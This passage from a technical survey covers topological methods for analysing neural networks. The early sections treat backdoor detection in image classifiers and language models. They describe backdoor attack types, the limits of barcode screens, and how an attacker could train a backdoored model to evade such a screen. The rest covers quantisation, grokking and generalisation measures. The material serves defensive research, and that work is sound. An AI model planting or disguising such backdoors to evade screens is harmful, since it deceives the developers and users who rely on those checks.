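| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 42 | 74 | 72 |
| Universal litmus patterns | 62 | 63 | 82 | 79 |
| TEN-GUARD | not tested | not tested | 89 | 86 |

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that switches a network's predictions to one class. Universal litmus patterns are artificial images, optimised so that a network's responses to them reveal a backdoor. Both methods did much better in the later test. Zheng and colleagues had run Neural Cleanse with its default settings and shortened the training of the litmus patterns to save time, which probably exaggerated their method's advantage. The two tests used different splits and settings, so small differences between their results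 mean little. But the topological detector's 69% on DenseNet-121 is well below the later 79% for the litmus patterns and 86% for TEN-GUARD. It was also one percentage point less accurate than the litmus patterns in Zheng and colleagues' own test.

### Other attacks, architectures and faults

In all these tests, Zheng and colleagues trained the detector on networks with the same architecture and the same type of trigger as the networks they tested it on. They report no test on an unseen architecture or a new type of trigger.

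Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (*Be Persistent*, 2024) applied the same correlation barcodes to more attacks. They trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of eight kinds of backdoor, plus 70 clean ones, and averaged the lifetimes of each network's five longest-lived loops. They compared the groups with significance tests but didn't report detection rates. The last column of the table gives an AUC estimated from the published averages and spreads, assuming the values are normally distributed.

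| Training data | Average lifetime of top five loops | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.099 | – |
| WaNet (slightly warped images) | 0.108 | 58% |
| Blended (a faint overlaid pattern) | 0.119 | 70% |
| Refool (artificial reflections) | 0.138 | 80% |
| BadNets (a visible patch) | 0.176 | 97% |
| Label-consistent (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 0.195 | 99% |

The signal is strong for a visible patch, like the trigger Zheng and colleagues used, and almost absent for warping. A classifier that used all 12 numbers might do better than this single average, but the differences between attacks would probably remain.

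Faults other than backdoors can also make the loops last longer. In face classifiers trained to recognise blonde hair, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the top loops lasted 57% longer in gender-biased networks than in networks trained to avoid the bias. The Refool backdoor lengthened them by only 39%. The researchers regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because one tool could reveal many kinds of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a misleading clue. But an alarm from a backdoor screen therefore doesn't establish that anyone tampered with the model.

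Their results for another kind of altered data depended on the architecture. "Unlearnable" images contain tiny changes meant to stop networks from learning anything useful from them. On ResNet-18, all six methods of making such images increased the average loop lifetime, and one of them, error-minimising noise, doubled it. On DenseNet-121, four of the six reduced it, including error-minimising noise. A rule learned on one architecture could therefore give the wrong answer on another.

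Detectors that don't use barcodes have had similar trouble. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that a technique that works for images often fails for text, and that the teams had to work hard to adapt it. They say trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. They also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model accidentally learns from misleading patterns in its data and that an attacker can exploit like a planted backdoor.

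Some later work uses topology for other purposes. *TopoTrigger*, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, uses persistent homology to favour reconstructed triggers that form few separate pieces. This makes the search easier when the real trigger is a compact patch, but the method measures the shape of the trigger, not of the activations. *TED++* (2025) draws on Topological Evolution Dynamics to find individual inputs that contain a trigger, so it protects a suspect model in use instead of deciding whether the model is safe.

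Reese and colleagues describe backdoor detection in large language models as unsolved. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. One method that looks for unusually well-memorised text reached an AUC of 100% in one competition round, but it assumes that the model has memorised the trigger and its response as a rare sequence.

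### TopoQuant and compressed language models

Models can also change without being attacked. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can alter the model's behaviour. *TopoQuant* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether barcodes can measure this effect. It compares each compressed model directly with its original, which someone screening for backdoors usually can't do.

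TopoQuant uses weights, not activations. In each transformer block, the query and key matrices help determine which tokens attend to which, and the value matrix determines what information passes between them. Rababah and colleagues compute cosine distances within each matrix and build an H0 barcode, stopping the filtration at a distance of 0.8. They then compare the barcodes of the original and compressed models in several ways, including a version of the Wasserstein distance.

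They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in eight compressed versions with 2 to 8 bits per weight. To see whether compression had changed attention, they took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and found the three tokens that the last token attended to most in each block. The agreement score is the number of tokens that the original and compressed models share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. If the models share two of their three tokens, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

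For Mistral 7B on the science questions of the ARC benchmark, agreement fell from 0.99 at 8 bits to 0.93 with a 4-bit format, 0.87 at 3 bits and 0.66 at 2 bits. The barcodes also changed little down to about 4 bits and much more below that. But in Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was only 0.74 at 8 bits, even though the barcodes had hardly changed. Rababah and colleagues write that agreement typically exceeds 0.98 at high precision, but this isn't true of either Llama model.

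They then predicted each block's agreement score from the barcode differences, from basic facts about the compression, or from both. The table shows the highest share of variation (R²) that any of three prediction methods explained.

| Benchmark | Barcode differences | Basic facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| HellaSwag | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| WinoGrande | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

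The basic facts, such as the number of bits and whether the block is early or late, predict agreement much better than topology does and require almost no computation. Adding topology improves the prediction, but the basic facts listed for this comparison don't include the model's name. Agreement differs greatly between the Llama models and the other two, so the barcode differences may help partly by indicating which model a block comes from. Adding the name to the basic facts, or testing on a model left out of training, would show how much of the improvement remains.

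Rababah and colleagues call topological drift an early warning of changes that accuracy can miss. Their experiments don't show that it predicts changed behaviour better than accuracy or output divergence (how far two models' output probabilities differ). The researchers predict overlap in attention, not changes in the model's answers, and they don't test accuracy or divergence as predictors. A suitable test would use all three measures to predict how often the compressed model changes its answer on new questions. It would also include the average size of the rounding error, which is a simpler measure of how much the weights have changed.

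TopoQuant is faster than a full benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 21 minutes, compared with about 77 minutes or more for ARC. But TopoQuant's time includes running prompts on both models to measure attention agreement, and an operator who does that can compare the models' outputs directly.

### Alterations missing from the training set

A screen trained on known backdoors learns what distinguishes models with those backdoors from clean ones, which may not apply to a new kind of backdoor. Suppose an operator who knows only about visible patches sets the threshold at 0.1375, halfway between the averages that Dolatabadi and colleagues report for clean and BadNets networks. If the values follow bell curves, the screen would catch about 88% of BadNets networks and falsely flag 6% of clean ones. It would catch only about 21% of WaNet networks, although their hidden behaviour works almost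 every time the trigger appears.

Some screens do transfer to new conditions. Reese and colleagues describe a non-topological detector for game-playing agents that had an AUC of 99% in one game environment and 98% in a randomised version, without further tuning. But the game and the general type of attack were similar. An attacker who knows about a topological screen could train the backdoored model to keep its neuron correlations close to normal. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this attack.

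Adding more kinds of backdoor to the training set helps only with known attacks, and it takes many models. *TopoTrigger*'s classifier gained about ten percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of models in its training set. Producing that many models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models, which cost far more to train.

An operator could instead learn the normal range of barcode statistics from clean models alone and flag any model outside it. This requires no examples of backdoors, but it still requires many comparable clean models, and harmless changes such as quantisation or new training data could cause false alarms. It would also miss a backdoor like WaNet, whose barcode statistics mostly stay within the normal range.

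## Observations of representations during training

Backdoor screens examine a model after training. Developers can also save checkpoints during training and compute a barcode for each, using the same inputs. If the barcode changed before the model's behaviour did, it could give an early warning. A barcode that changes only when behaviour does adds little where developers can test the model directly, though it could still help when they have no labelled test data.

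### Early observations

Naitzat and colleagues studied only fully trained networks, but Wheeler and colleagues also computed persistence landscapes during training. They trained 100 networks on the nine-disk data and ten on handwritten digits, and measured each network at chosen levels of accuracy. Complexity often rose with training, so a rise is not a sign that training has gone wrong. Larger activations alone can't explain the rise, because the researchers rescaled each point cloud before computing its barcode.

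In work described by Ballester and colleagues, Corneanu and colleagues tried to make use of such changes. They built correlation clouds of neurons from LeNet, a small image classifier, and counted the holes at each distance. The distance with the most holes increased as the network learned, then decreased when the network began to overfit, meaning it fit details of the training data that don't carry over to new data. They proposed stopping training at that point, though the decrease marks the start of overfitting and doesn't predict it.

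Barannikov and colleagues (2022) compared the activations at each stage of training with those of the finished network and found that the topological difference shrank as training went on. This measure requires the finished network, so it can't be used to make forecasts during training.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained over a thousand convolutional networks and examined their filters. During training, the filters repeatedly formed a circle of edges at different angles, because an edge rotated far enough returns to its original orientation. The clearest topological change found during training also comes from a task with a circular structure.

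### Why modular addition should create a loop

Grokking is a late jump from memorising to generalising. A network soon answers all its training examples correctly but does badly on new ones until, often thousands of steps later, its accuracy on them rises to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

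*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. The usual training metrics don't distinguish the two cases, so a signal from inside the network could be valuable.

A network can solve the task by giving each number an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which wrap around by themselves. With a prime modulus p, the number k gets the position

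(cos(2πfk/p), sin(2πfk/p))

where f, the frequency, is how many times the points go around the circle as k runs from 0 to p. Any whole-number f from 1 to p − 1 gives the same p evenly spaced positions, only with the numbers in a different order.

For p = 197 and a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are 0.03 apart, so a loop appears at that distance. It disappears at about 1.74, when triangles become large enough to enclose the centre. Its lifetime is about 1.70, or 85% of the circle's diameter. Trained networks usually combine several frequencies, which gives each number a position on several circles. Numbers that are close on one circle can be far apart on another, so the loops appear at larger distances and have shorter lifetimes.

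The expected shape also depends on the layer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses persistent homology to distinguish discs, circles and tori (doughnut-shaped surfaces) at different stages of networks that perform modular addition. Each point cloud has 59² = 3,481 points, one for each pair of numbers. A layer that represents the two numbers as separate angles produces a torus, which has two independent loops and a cavity, while a layer that represents only their sum as an angle produces a circle.

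Most tasks have no such structure. For example, the shapes of the digits 0 to 9 have no natural cyclic order, so a network can recognise them without arranging their images in a ring.

### The loop appears when the network generalises

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer and a simpler network with three hidden layers on modular addition with the primes 113, 149 and 197. They trained each network on 20%, 25% or 30% of all possible sums for 60,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and repeated every setting with five random seeds.

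In their main point cloud, each number is a point whose coordinates are its embedding, the 128 learned values that the network receives in place of the number. They centred and normalised each cloud before computing its barcode.

In the transformer with p = 197, the longest H1 lifetime stayed at about 0.08 while the network was memorising, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as test accuracy rose. This happened around steps 15,000 to 20,000 when the network trained on 30% of the sums, and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 when it trained on 20%. In the simpler network, the longest lifetime reached 0.29 to 0.35 in the embeddings and 0.4 to 0.5 in the third hidden layer. The other primes gave similar results.

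The total H1 lifetime in the transformer also rose, from about 20 to between 30 and 50. The longest lifetime grew by less than 0.2, so nearly all of the increase came from other loops, and there must be hundreds of them. Symmetry could explain them. If the numbers are evenly spaced on several circles, adding 1 to every number moves the cloud onto itself, so a small loop in one place has copies all the way around. The total is a less dependable signal, since it fell for the primes 113 and 149 in the third hidden layer of the simpler network while the longest lifetime rose.

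Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Grokking* two months before Tang and colleagues, who describe their own study as the first of its kind to their knowledge. The earlier study used a modulus of 97 and a much deeper transformer, with 48 layers. The longest H1 lifetime was negligible before grokking and rose sharply when it occurred.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that the numbers lay in the right order around the ring and that combining two numbers' positions gave the position of their sum. A barcode can't show this, because shuffling the numbers among the same positions would leave the barcode unchanged, even though the network could no longer add.

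### Controls and correlations

Tang and colleagues tested whether the change depends on generalisation by randomly permuting some of the training labels, which makes the rule harder to find. The transformer still grokked with up to 10% of the labels permuted, but not with 20% or more. The table shows the rank correlation between test accuracy and each of two barcode statistics of the transformer's embeddings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities always rise together, and −1 means that one always falls when the other rises.

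| Labels permuted | Total H0 lifetime | Longest H1 lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.75 | 0.77 |
| 1% | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5% | −0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10% | −0.91 | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.20 | 0.08 |

The highest correlation for the longest H1 lifetime, 0.81, came from the transformer's first layer. In its second layer, with correct labels, the correlation was −0.23, so the choice of layer matters even in a network this small.

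The control shows that long training and memorisation don't create the loop by themselves. The curves are better evidence for this than the correlations, because test accuracy hardly changes when a network doesn't generalise, so no statistic can follow it closely. The curves show the longest lifetime rising less as the researchers permute more labels. In the simpler network's deeper layers, the correlations remained strong with 50% of the labels permuted and disappeared only at 100%.

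The H0 statistics tracked accuracy about as well as the longest loop did, and better when 10% of the labels were permuted. The total H0 lifetime falls when the points representing numbers move closer to their nearest neighbours relative to the size of the cloud. The loop shows what the network has learned, but a developer who only wants to know when grokking happened could measure distances between neighbours instead.

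Tang and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, where the result was much less clear. The longest H1 lifetime rose slowly, without a sharp jump, and no single loop stood out. The total H1 lifetime rose until about step 25,000 to 50,000 and then declined. They attribute this to the task's lack of cyclic structure.

Test accuracy on the digits also improved more gradually, so a sudden topological change was unlikely. The setting is also artificial. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers produce grokking outside algorithmic tasks by greatly enlarging a network's initial weights, and that studies without this step report ordinary generalisation. Tang and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights in their digit experiments.

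### Does the signal come early?

Tang and colleagues measured timing by finding the time shift at which changes in a barcode statistic best matched changes in test accuracy. In the transformer, the statistic changed about 1,000 steps, or two checkpoints, after accuracy did. In the simpler network, both changed at about the same time, so the statistic gave no advance warning in either network. The researchers suggest that the transformer first learns to produce the right answers and then reorganises its representations.

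A rival signal, the local intrinsic dimension that the LID detector uses for adversarial images, may change slightly sooner. Both Tang and colleagues and Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, use an estimator called TwoNN, which compares a point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to its second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, then

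P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. The share falls to a quarter in a plane and to about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The method finds the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances. Unlike the mean H0 death, the estimate stays the same when the whole cloud expands uniformly.

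For p = 197, Tang and colleagues found that the mean local dimension rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and fell to near 5 at grokking. Ruppik and colleagues had earlier trained networks on 10% to 50% of the sums and found the same pattern in the networks that generalised. The dimension began to fall when validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples) began to rise. The networks trained on 10% or 15% of the sums didn't generalise, and their dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat.

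They computed the dimension from training examples alone, so it can show without held-out data that generalisation has begun. The dimension falls as validation accuracy first improves, before only the later part of the rise, although they describe the fall as predicting grokking.

These results don't establish whether dimension or topology reacts first. Tang and colleagues measured loops mainly in the embeddings and dimension in the second layer, and they report a timing analysis only for the barcode statistics. Computing the barcodes took only about two minutes per network because the main clouds had at most 197 points. Estimating the dimension took six minutes and used 2,000 points.

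The dimension is useful on more tasks because it doesn't depend on a loop. Ruppik and colleagues used it to follow the training of a model that tracks what a user wants in a conversation. The model's validation loss reached its minimum after 7,500 training batches, but accuracy kept improving and the dimension kept falling until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.

In a model that recognises emotions, the dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model overfitted. Even there, stopping training at the minimum would have been too early for the rarer emotions, on which performance was still improving.

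Fourier analysis explains more about modular addition than either measure. It splits the embeddings into frequencies and finds those the network relies on. Using a method Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023, Tang and colleagues kept only the dominant frequencies, or removed them, and measured the effect on accuracy. This tests whether the circular structure produces the answers, while a barcode only shows that the structure exists. Unlike a barcode, however, Fourier analysis requires the analyst to know how the numbers are ordered. Tang and colleagues report this comparison for one representative run, in which the Fourier measures also closely followed test accuracy.

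Some signals that don't use topology seem to come earlier. According to *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the curvature of the loss (how sharply the error changes when the weights move in certain directions) begins to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) finds that the cosine similarity between embeddings forecasts the rise in test accuracy on modular addition. However, the overall size of the weights typically changes at or after the transition, according to *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a measure based on how well a network separates the classes. Step counts from different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but barcodes have yet to show any lead on this task.

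### Language models during fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) looked for topological changes in larger models. They fine-tuned TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 mini and Mistral 7B on assistant responses that people had preferred. One set was aimed at helpfulness, one at harmlessness, and one mixed the two. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Training lasted 300 or 400 steps, so the study covers a short stage at the end of a model's development, not its original training.

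At each checkpoint, they recorded the last token's activations in five layers for 250 fixed prompts of each kind. They drew 64 overlapping samples of 160 points from each resulting point cloud and computed the same kind of 41-number summary as Fay and colleagues. To measure the speed of change, they took the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints. For about the first 50 steps, they saved a checkpoint every five steps.

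In all four models, the speed rose to a peak within about 20 steps and then declined. To test whether the change was really concentrated early, the researchers calculated

C = change in the first third of training / total change

They then shuffled the order of the checkpoints many times and recalculated C. The real value was significantly higher than the shuffled ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. Runs with new random seeds reproduced the peak in the three models they retested. The shuffle test confirms that change was fastest early in training, but any quantity that changes quickly at first and then settles would pass it.

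Simpler measures detected the same burst. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between points all rose early and then returned to baseline, while the barcodes kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this continuing change as a reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

However, noise could contribute to it. A random cloud of the same size has about 238 loops, and small movements of hundreds of short bars can add up to a sizeable Wasserstein distance. All three simpler measures also describe the cloud as a whole. The prompts were the same at every checkpoint, so another baseline could measure how far each prompt's activations moved between checkpoints.

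The distance between two barcodes also doesn't show whether an old loop has changed or a new one has replaced it. Zigzag persistence, which HalluZig uses to follow loops between layers, could follow them between checkpoints. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) develops this idea for a model's capabilities, as measured by test scores, and works through a small four-stage example.

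### Barcodes and behaviour in the fine-tuned models

Malhotra and colleagues compared this timing with the model's behaviour by measuring how much its next-token probabilities changed between checkpoints. The table shows the step at which the barcodes changed fastest, then the step at which the outputs did.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
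| Phi-3 mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

The barcodes peaked one checkpoint earlier in five runs and at the same checkpoint in four. If leads and lags were equally likely, five leads and no lags would occur about 3% of the time, but runs of the same model tend to resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. Because checkpoints were five steps apart, a recorded lead of five steps could be anywhere from just over zero to just under ten. Even a real lead of this size would give a developer little time to react.

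In the three models without earlier instruction training, the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3% although the barcodes changed. In Phi-3 mini, which already had such training, the rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. The refusal test used only 60 prompts, so it could easily miss a small change. The next-token probabilities of the first three models did change, so their behaviour wasn't constant.

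The persistent entropy of the H0 features fell in the three models without instruction training but rose in Phi-3 mini. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' different starting points, but only one model was instruction-trained, so something else about Phi-3 could be the cause. A monitor would have to watch for both increases and decreases.

The early burst doesn't indicate what a model is being trained to do. With three seeds for each set of responses, helpful, harmless and mixed training differed no more than expected by chance (p ≥ 0.92 in all three models tested). The barcodes differed more by the end of training, mainly in how far they had moved and less in direction. However, each set of responses had only one full-length run per model, so there is no valid way to test whether the training data caused the difference.

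Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not treat the 64 overlapping samples as independent evidence. Doing so would have made the differences look far more certain. The final differences also depended on which tokens were used. In an exploratory test that used the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of only the last one, the researchers found almost no differences in the two models they checked.

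## Measures taken from weights and training paths, and later checks on them

Developers can also follow training without looking at activations. Neural persistence summarises a network's weights at one moment, while the persistent homology dimension describes the path the weights take during training. Both were proposed as ways to judge, without held-out data, whether a network had learned well. Other researchers later tested both against simpler statistics and under harder conditions. Few topological signals have been tested in these ways.

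### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat the connections between two neighbouring layers as a graph. The strength of each edge is the absolute value of the learned weight, divided by the largest absolute weight in the network. The barcode comes from the maximum spanning tree, as in Topological Uncertainty. Neurons start at the value 1, so a tree edge of strength w gives an H0 lifetime of 1 − w. In the usual version, the neural persistence of a layer is

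√(1 + Σ (1 − w)²)

The added 1 represents the component that never merges. For two layers with m and n neurons, dividing by √(m + n − 1) gives a score between 0 and 1. The network's score is the average over its layers.

In the earlier example with two neurons in each layer, the weights 1, −3, 0.5 and 4 become 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and 1. The spanning tree keeps 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so the neural persistence is about 1.27, or 0.74 after dividing by √3. The score is high when most edges in the tree are weak compared with the strongest weight in the network.

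Rieck and colleagues used the score to decide when to stop training. Developers usually set aside labelled validation examples and stop when the loss on them no longer falls. Their rule instead stops when neural persistence has not risen for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the data), so all the labelled examples can be used for training. On Fashion-MNIST, averaged over 625 settings of the rule, it stopped half an epoch earlier than the validation-loss rule and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. It also kept working when they randomly permuted most of the labels, whereas the validation-loss rule triggered late or never.

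The rule was less dependable on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, some settings raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, but others trained for up to 15 extra epochs out of 80. When Rieck and colleagues applied the rule to a convolutional layer, accuracy fell by up to four points, and no setting both stopped training early and improved accuracy.

The value of the score also doesn't indicate whether a network performs well. Among small networks of the same design with final scores between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from about 10% to 86%. The rule uses only the moment when the score stops rising.

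### The role of weight variance

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, proved upper and lower bounds on neural persistence, using the fact that a neuron's strongest connection always belongs to the maximum spanning tree. The bounds suggest that the score depends on the variance of the weights and on whether the large weights are concentrated on a few neurons.

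To test the second property, they shuffled the weights within each matrix, which changes their arrangement but not their values. In classifiers with a single layer, shuffling changed the score considerably, because large weights are concentrated on the most informative pixels. In networks with two to four layers, shuffling made a significant difference to the score in 60 of 72 tests on first layers and in none of 144 tests on later layers.

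With independent samples, about seven of those 144 tests would have been significant by chance. A shuffled matrix contains the same weights as the original, which makes the test too conservative, so it may have missed small effects of arrangement. Those effects can't be large, because most changes in later layers were below 0.02, about as much as the score varies between training runs.

Among networks with the same design and training data, the logarithm of the variance of the weights explained between 93% and 99.9% of the variation in neural persistence. Using this variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training led to 1.3 to 2.3 more epochs on average, and test accuracy was equal or very slightly higher.

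Rieck and colleagues had also shown that neural persistence distinguishes ordinary networks from those trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, or batch normalisation, which rescales activations. Girrbach and colleagues found that variance distinguishes them equally well on images of handwritten digits, and that neither measure does so on images of clothing. They also failed to reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with the original code and advice from its authors. They suspect that the trained networks differed in some way.

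### Deep graph persistence

As an alternative, Girrbach and colleagues propose deep graph persistence. They standardise the weights in each layer by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then link every input neuron to every output neuron. A path through the network has the strength of its weakest connection, and each link has the strength of the strongest path between its two neurons. If one path has connections of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.4, the link has strength 0.4. They compute the score from the maximum spanning tree of these links.

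The new score no longer follows the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. A version that multiplies the weights by an input's activations, as Topological Uncertainty does, did better. Girrbach and colleagues used it to detect batches containing corrupted images. The table shows the percentage of such batches that each method detected, with 100 images per batch. MAGDiff compares the edge weights of the final layer with class averages and doesn't compute a barcode.

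| Images and corruption | Softmax outputs | Topological Uncertainty | MAGDiff | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 19 | 31 | 38 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 12 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| Clothing, Gaussian noise | 43 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| Digits, Gaussian noise | 65 | 37 | 51 | 79 |
| Digits, blackened pixels | 67 | 62 | 66 | 58 |

Deep graph persistence was often the best at detecting noise, but it did worse than the other methods on rotated and enlarged images. Much of its advantage over Topological Uncertainty came from standardising the layers. For noisy digits, this step alone raised Topological Uncertainty's score from 37% to 75%. Linking inputs to outputs without standardising raised it to 68%, and making both changes raised it to 79%.

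### The dimension of a training path

The second measure describes how a network's weights move during training. Even after the loss has settled, the weights keep shifting because each step uses a different random batch of examples. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, treat all the weights at each step as one point. A network with a million weights gives points in a million-dimensional space, but its path may spread out in only a few dimensions.

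They estimate this number from minimum spanning trees. If n points are spread evenly over a region of dimension d, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the total length of the tree grows like n^(1 − 1/d). On a line, the total stays about the same as points are added. In a square, it doubles when the number of points quadruples. Birdal and colleagues take samples of different sizes from the path, plot the logarithm of the total length against the logarithm of n, and measure the slope m. The estimated dimension is then

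d = 1/(1 − m)

The persistent homology dimension is formally defined using the sum of the H0 lifetimes, each raised to a power α, for a finite set of points on the path. It is the smallest α (strictly, the infimum) for which this sum stays below one fixed limit for every such set.

The dimension matters because it appears in a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones. For a large enough number N of training examples, the following holds everywhere on the path with probability at least 1 − γ:

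gap ≤ 2B · √( ((d + 1) · ln²(N·L²) + ln(7M/γ)) / N )

B is the largest possible loss, L limits how quickly the loss changes as the weights move, and M measures how strongly the path depends on the particular training examples. With 50,000 examples and B and L both equal to 1, the part of the formula containing d gives a maximum gap of 0.17 when the dimension d is 2 and 0.24 when it is 5. The full limit is larger because it also includes M, whose value is unknown for a real network.

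In experiments, Birdal and colleagues found that networks with a lower dimension usually had a smaller gap. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the Kendall coefficients between dimension and gap were 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. This coefficient is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.36 means that the dimension ranked about 68% of the pairs correctly. The researchers also trained a small network to keep its dimension low, which improved its test accuracy, most of all at learning rates where it otherwise trained poorly.

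### Was it only the learning rate?

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, trained networks with 36 combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size. They measured distances along the path both as the Euclidean distance between weights and as the difference between two networks' losses on each training example, averaged over all examples. Dupuis and colleagues introduced the second distance in 2023. The table shows rank correlations with the generalisation gap. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights at the end of training.

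| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate divided by batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, digits | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

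The weight norm had the strongest correlation with the gap on house prices, and everywhere else its correlation was at least as strong as that of either dimension. The sign of its correlation depends on the task, though, while that of the Euclidean dimension was always positive, as the theory predicts. On images, the ratio of two settings chosen before training was as informative as the norm. The learning rate also affects how the points on the path are spread, so it could produce a correlation between dimension and gap even if neither influenced the other.

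Tan and colleagues therefore held the batch size fixed and statistically removed the effect of the learning rate for the four networks trained on house prices and digits, at six batch sizes each. For the Euclidean dimension, 16 of the 24 correlations were no longer significant. Of the eight that were, five were positive and three were negative. For the loss-based dimension, seven were not significant, and of the 17 that were, ten were positive and seven were negative.

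They suggest that the loss-based version may be the better measure, because the learning rate explains fewer of its correlations. But all seven of its negative correlations came from the house-price data, where a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A relationship that changes direction between datasets isn't a reliable basis for an alarm. The most consistent result was for the seven-layer network on digits, where the loss-based dimension had a positive correlation at every batch size.

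Adjusting for the learning rate can also hide a real effect. If the learning rate changes the dimension and the dimension in turn changes the gap, the adjustment removes much of the variation that would reveal the connection. It is therefore useful to make networks generalise badly by some means other than changing the learning rate.

### Random labels and wider networks

Tan and colleagues changed the starting weights. They first trained networks to memorise images with random labels, then trained them on the correct labels. These networks generalise worse than networks that start from random weights, so both dimensions should have been higher. They were higher for AlexNet, but lower for a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for the five-layer network on digits. In those two cases, a monitor based on dimension would have rated the worse networks as better. Tan and colleagues found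 no pattern that explained when the measure would fail.

They also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. As width increased, test accuracy rose, dipped and rose again (double descent), while the generalisation gap moved steadily in one direction. Neither dimension tracked the gap: the Euclidean dimension followed the double descent in accuracy, and the loss-based dimension varied erratically. These results are averages over only three networks per width.

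The failures don't disprove the theorem, because its limit on the gap can hold even when the dimension predicts the gap poorly. Tan and colleagues suggest that some of the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice, or that the part of the limit describing how the path depends on the data may be much larger than the part containing the dimension. To match the theory, they tested only basic training with a constant learning rate and no batch normalisation, so the measure may behave differently under more usual conditions.

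### Newer generalisation bounds

Tolga Birdal and Umut Şimşekli, two of the researchers behind the 2021 paper, helped revise the theory in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024). Real training takes a finite number of steps, and a finite set of points has dimension zero under the formal definition, so the earlier theory doesn't properly describe an actual training run. The 2024 bounds use quantities that can be computed directly from a finite path. One is the sum of H0 lifetimes, and another is magnitude, which roughly counts how many points are distinguishable at a given scale.

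Andreeva and colleagues report strong correlations between these quantities and the generalisation gap, including for transformers and for networks that process graphs. But their bounds contain the mutual information between the training data and the path, which nobody can compute in practice, so a developer can use the topological quantities to rank networks but not to calculate a guaranteed limit on the gap.

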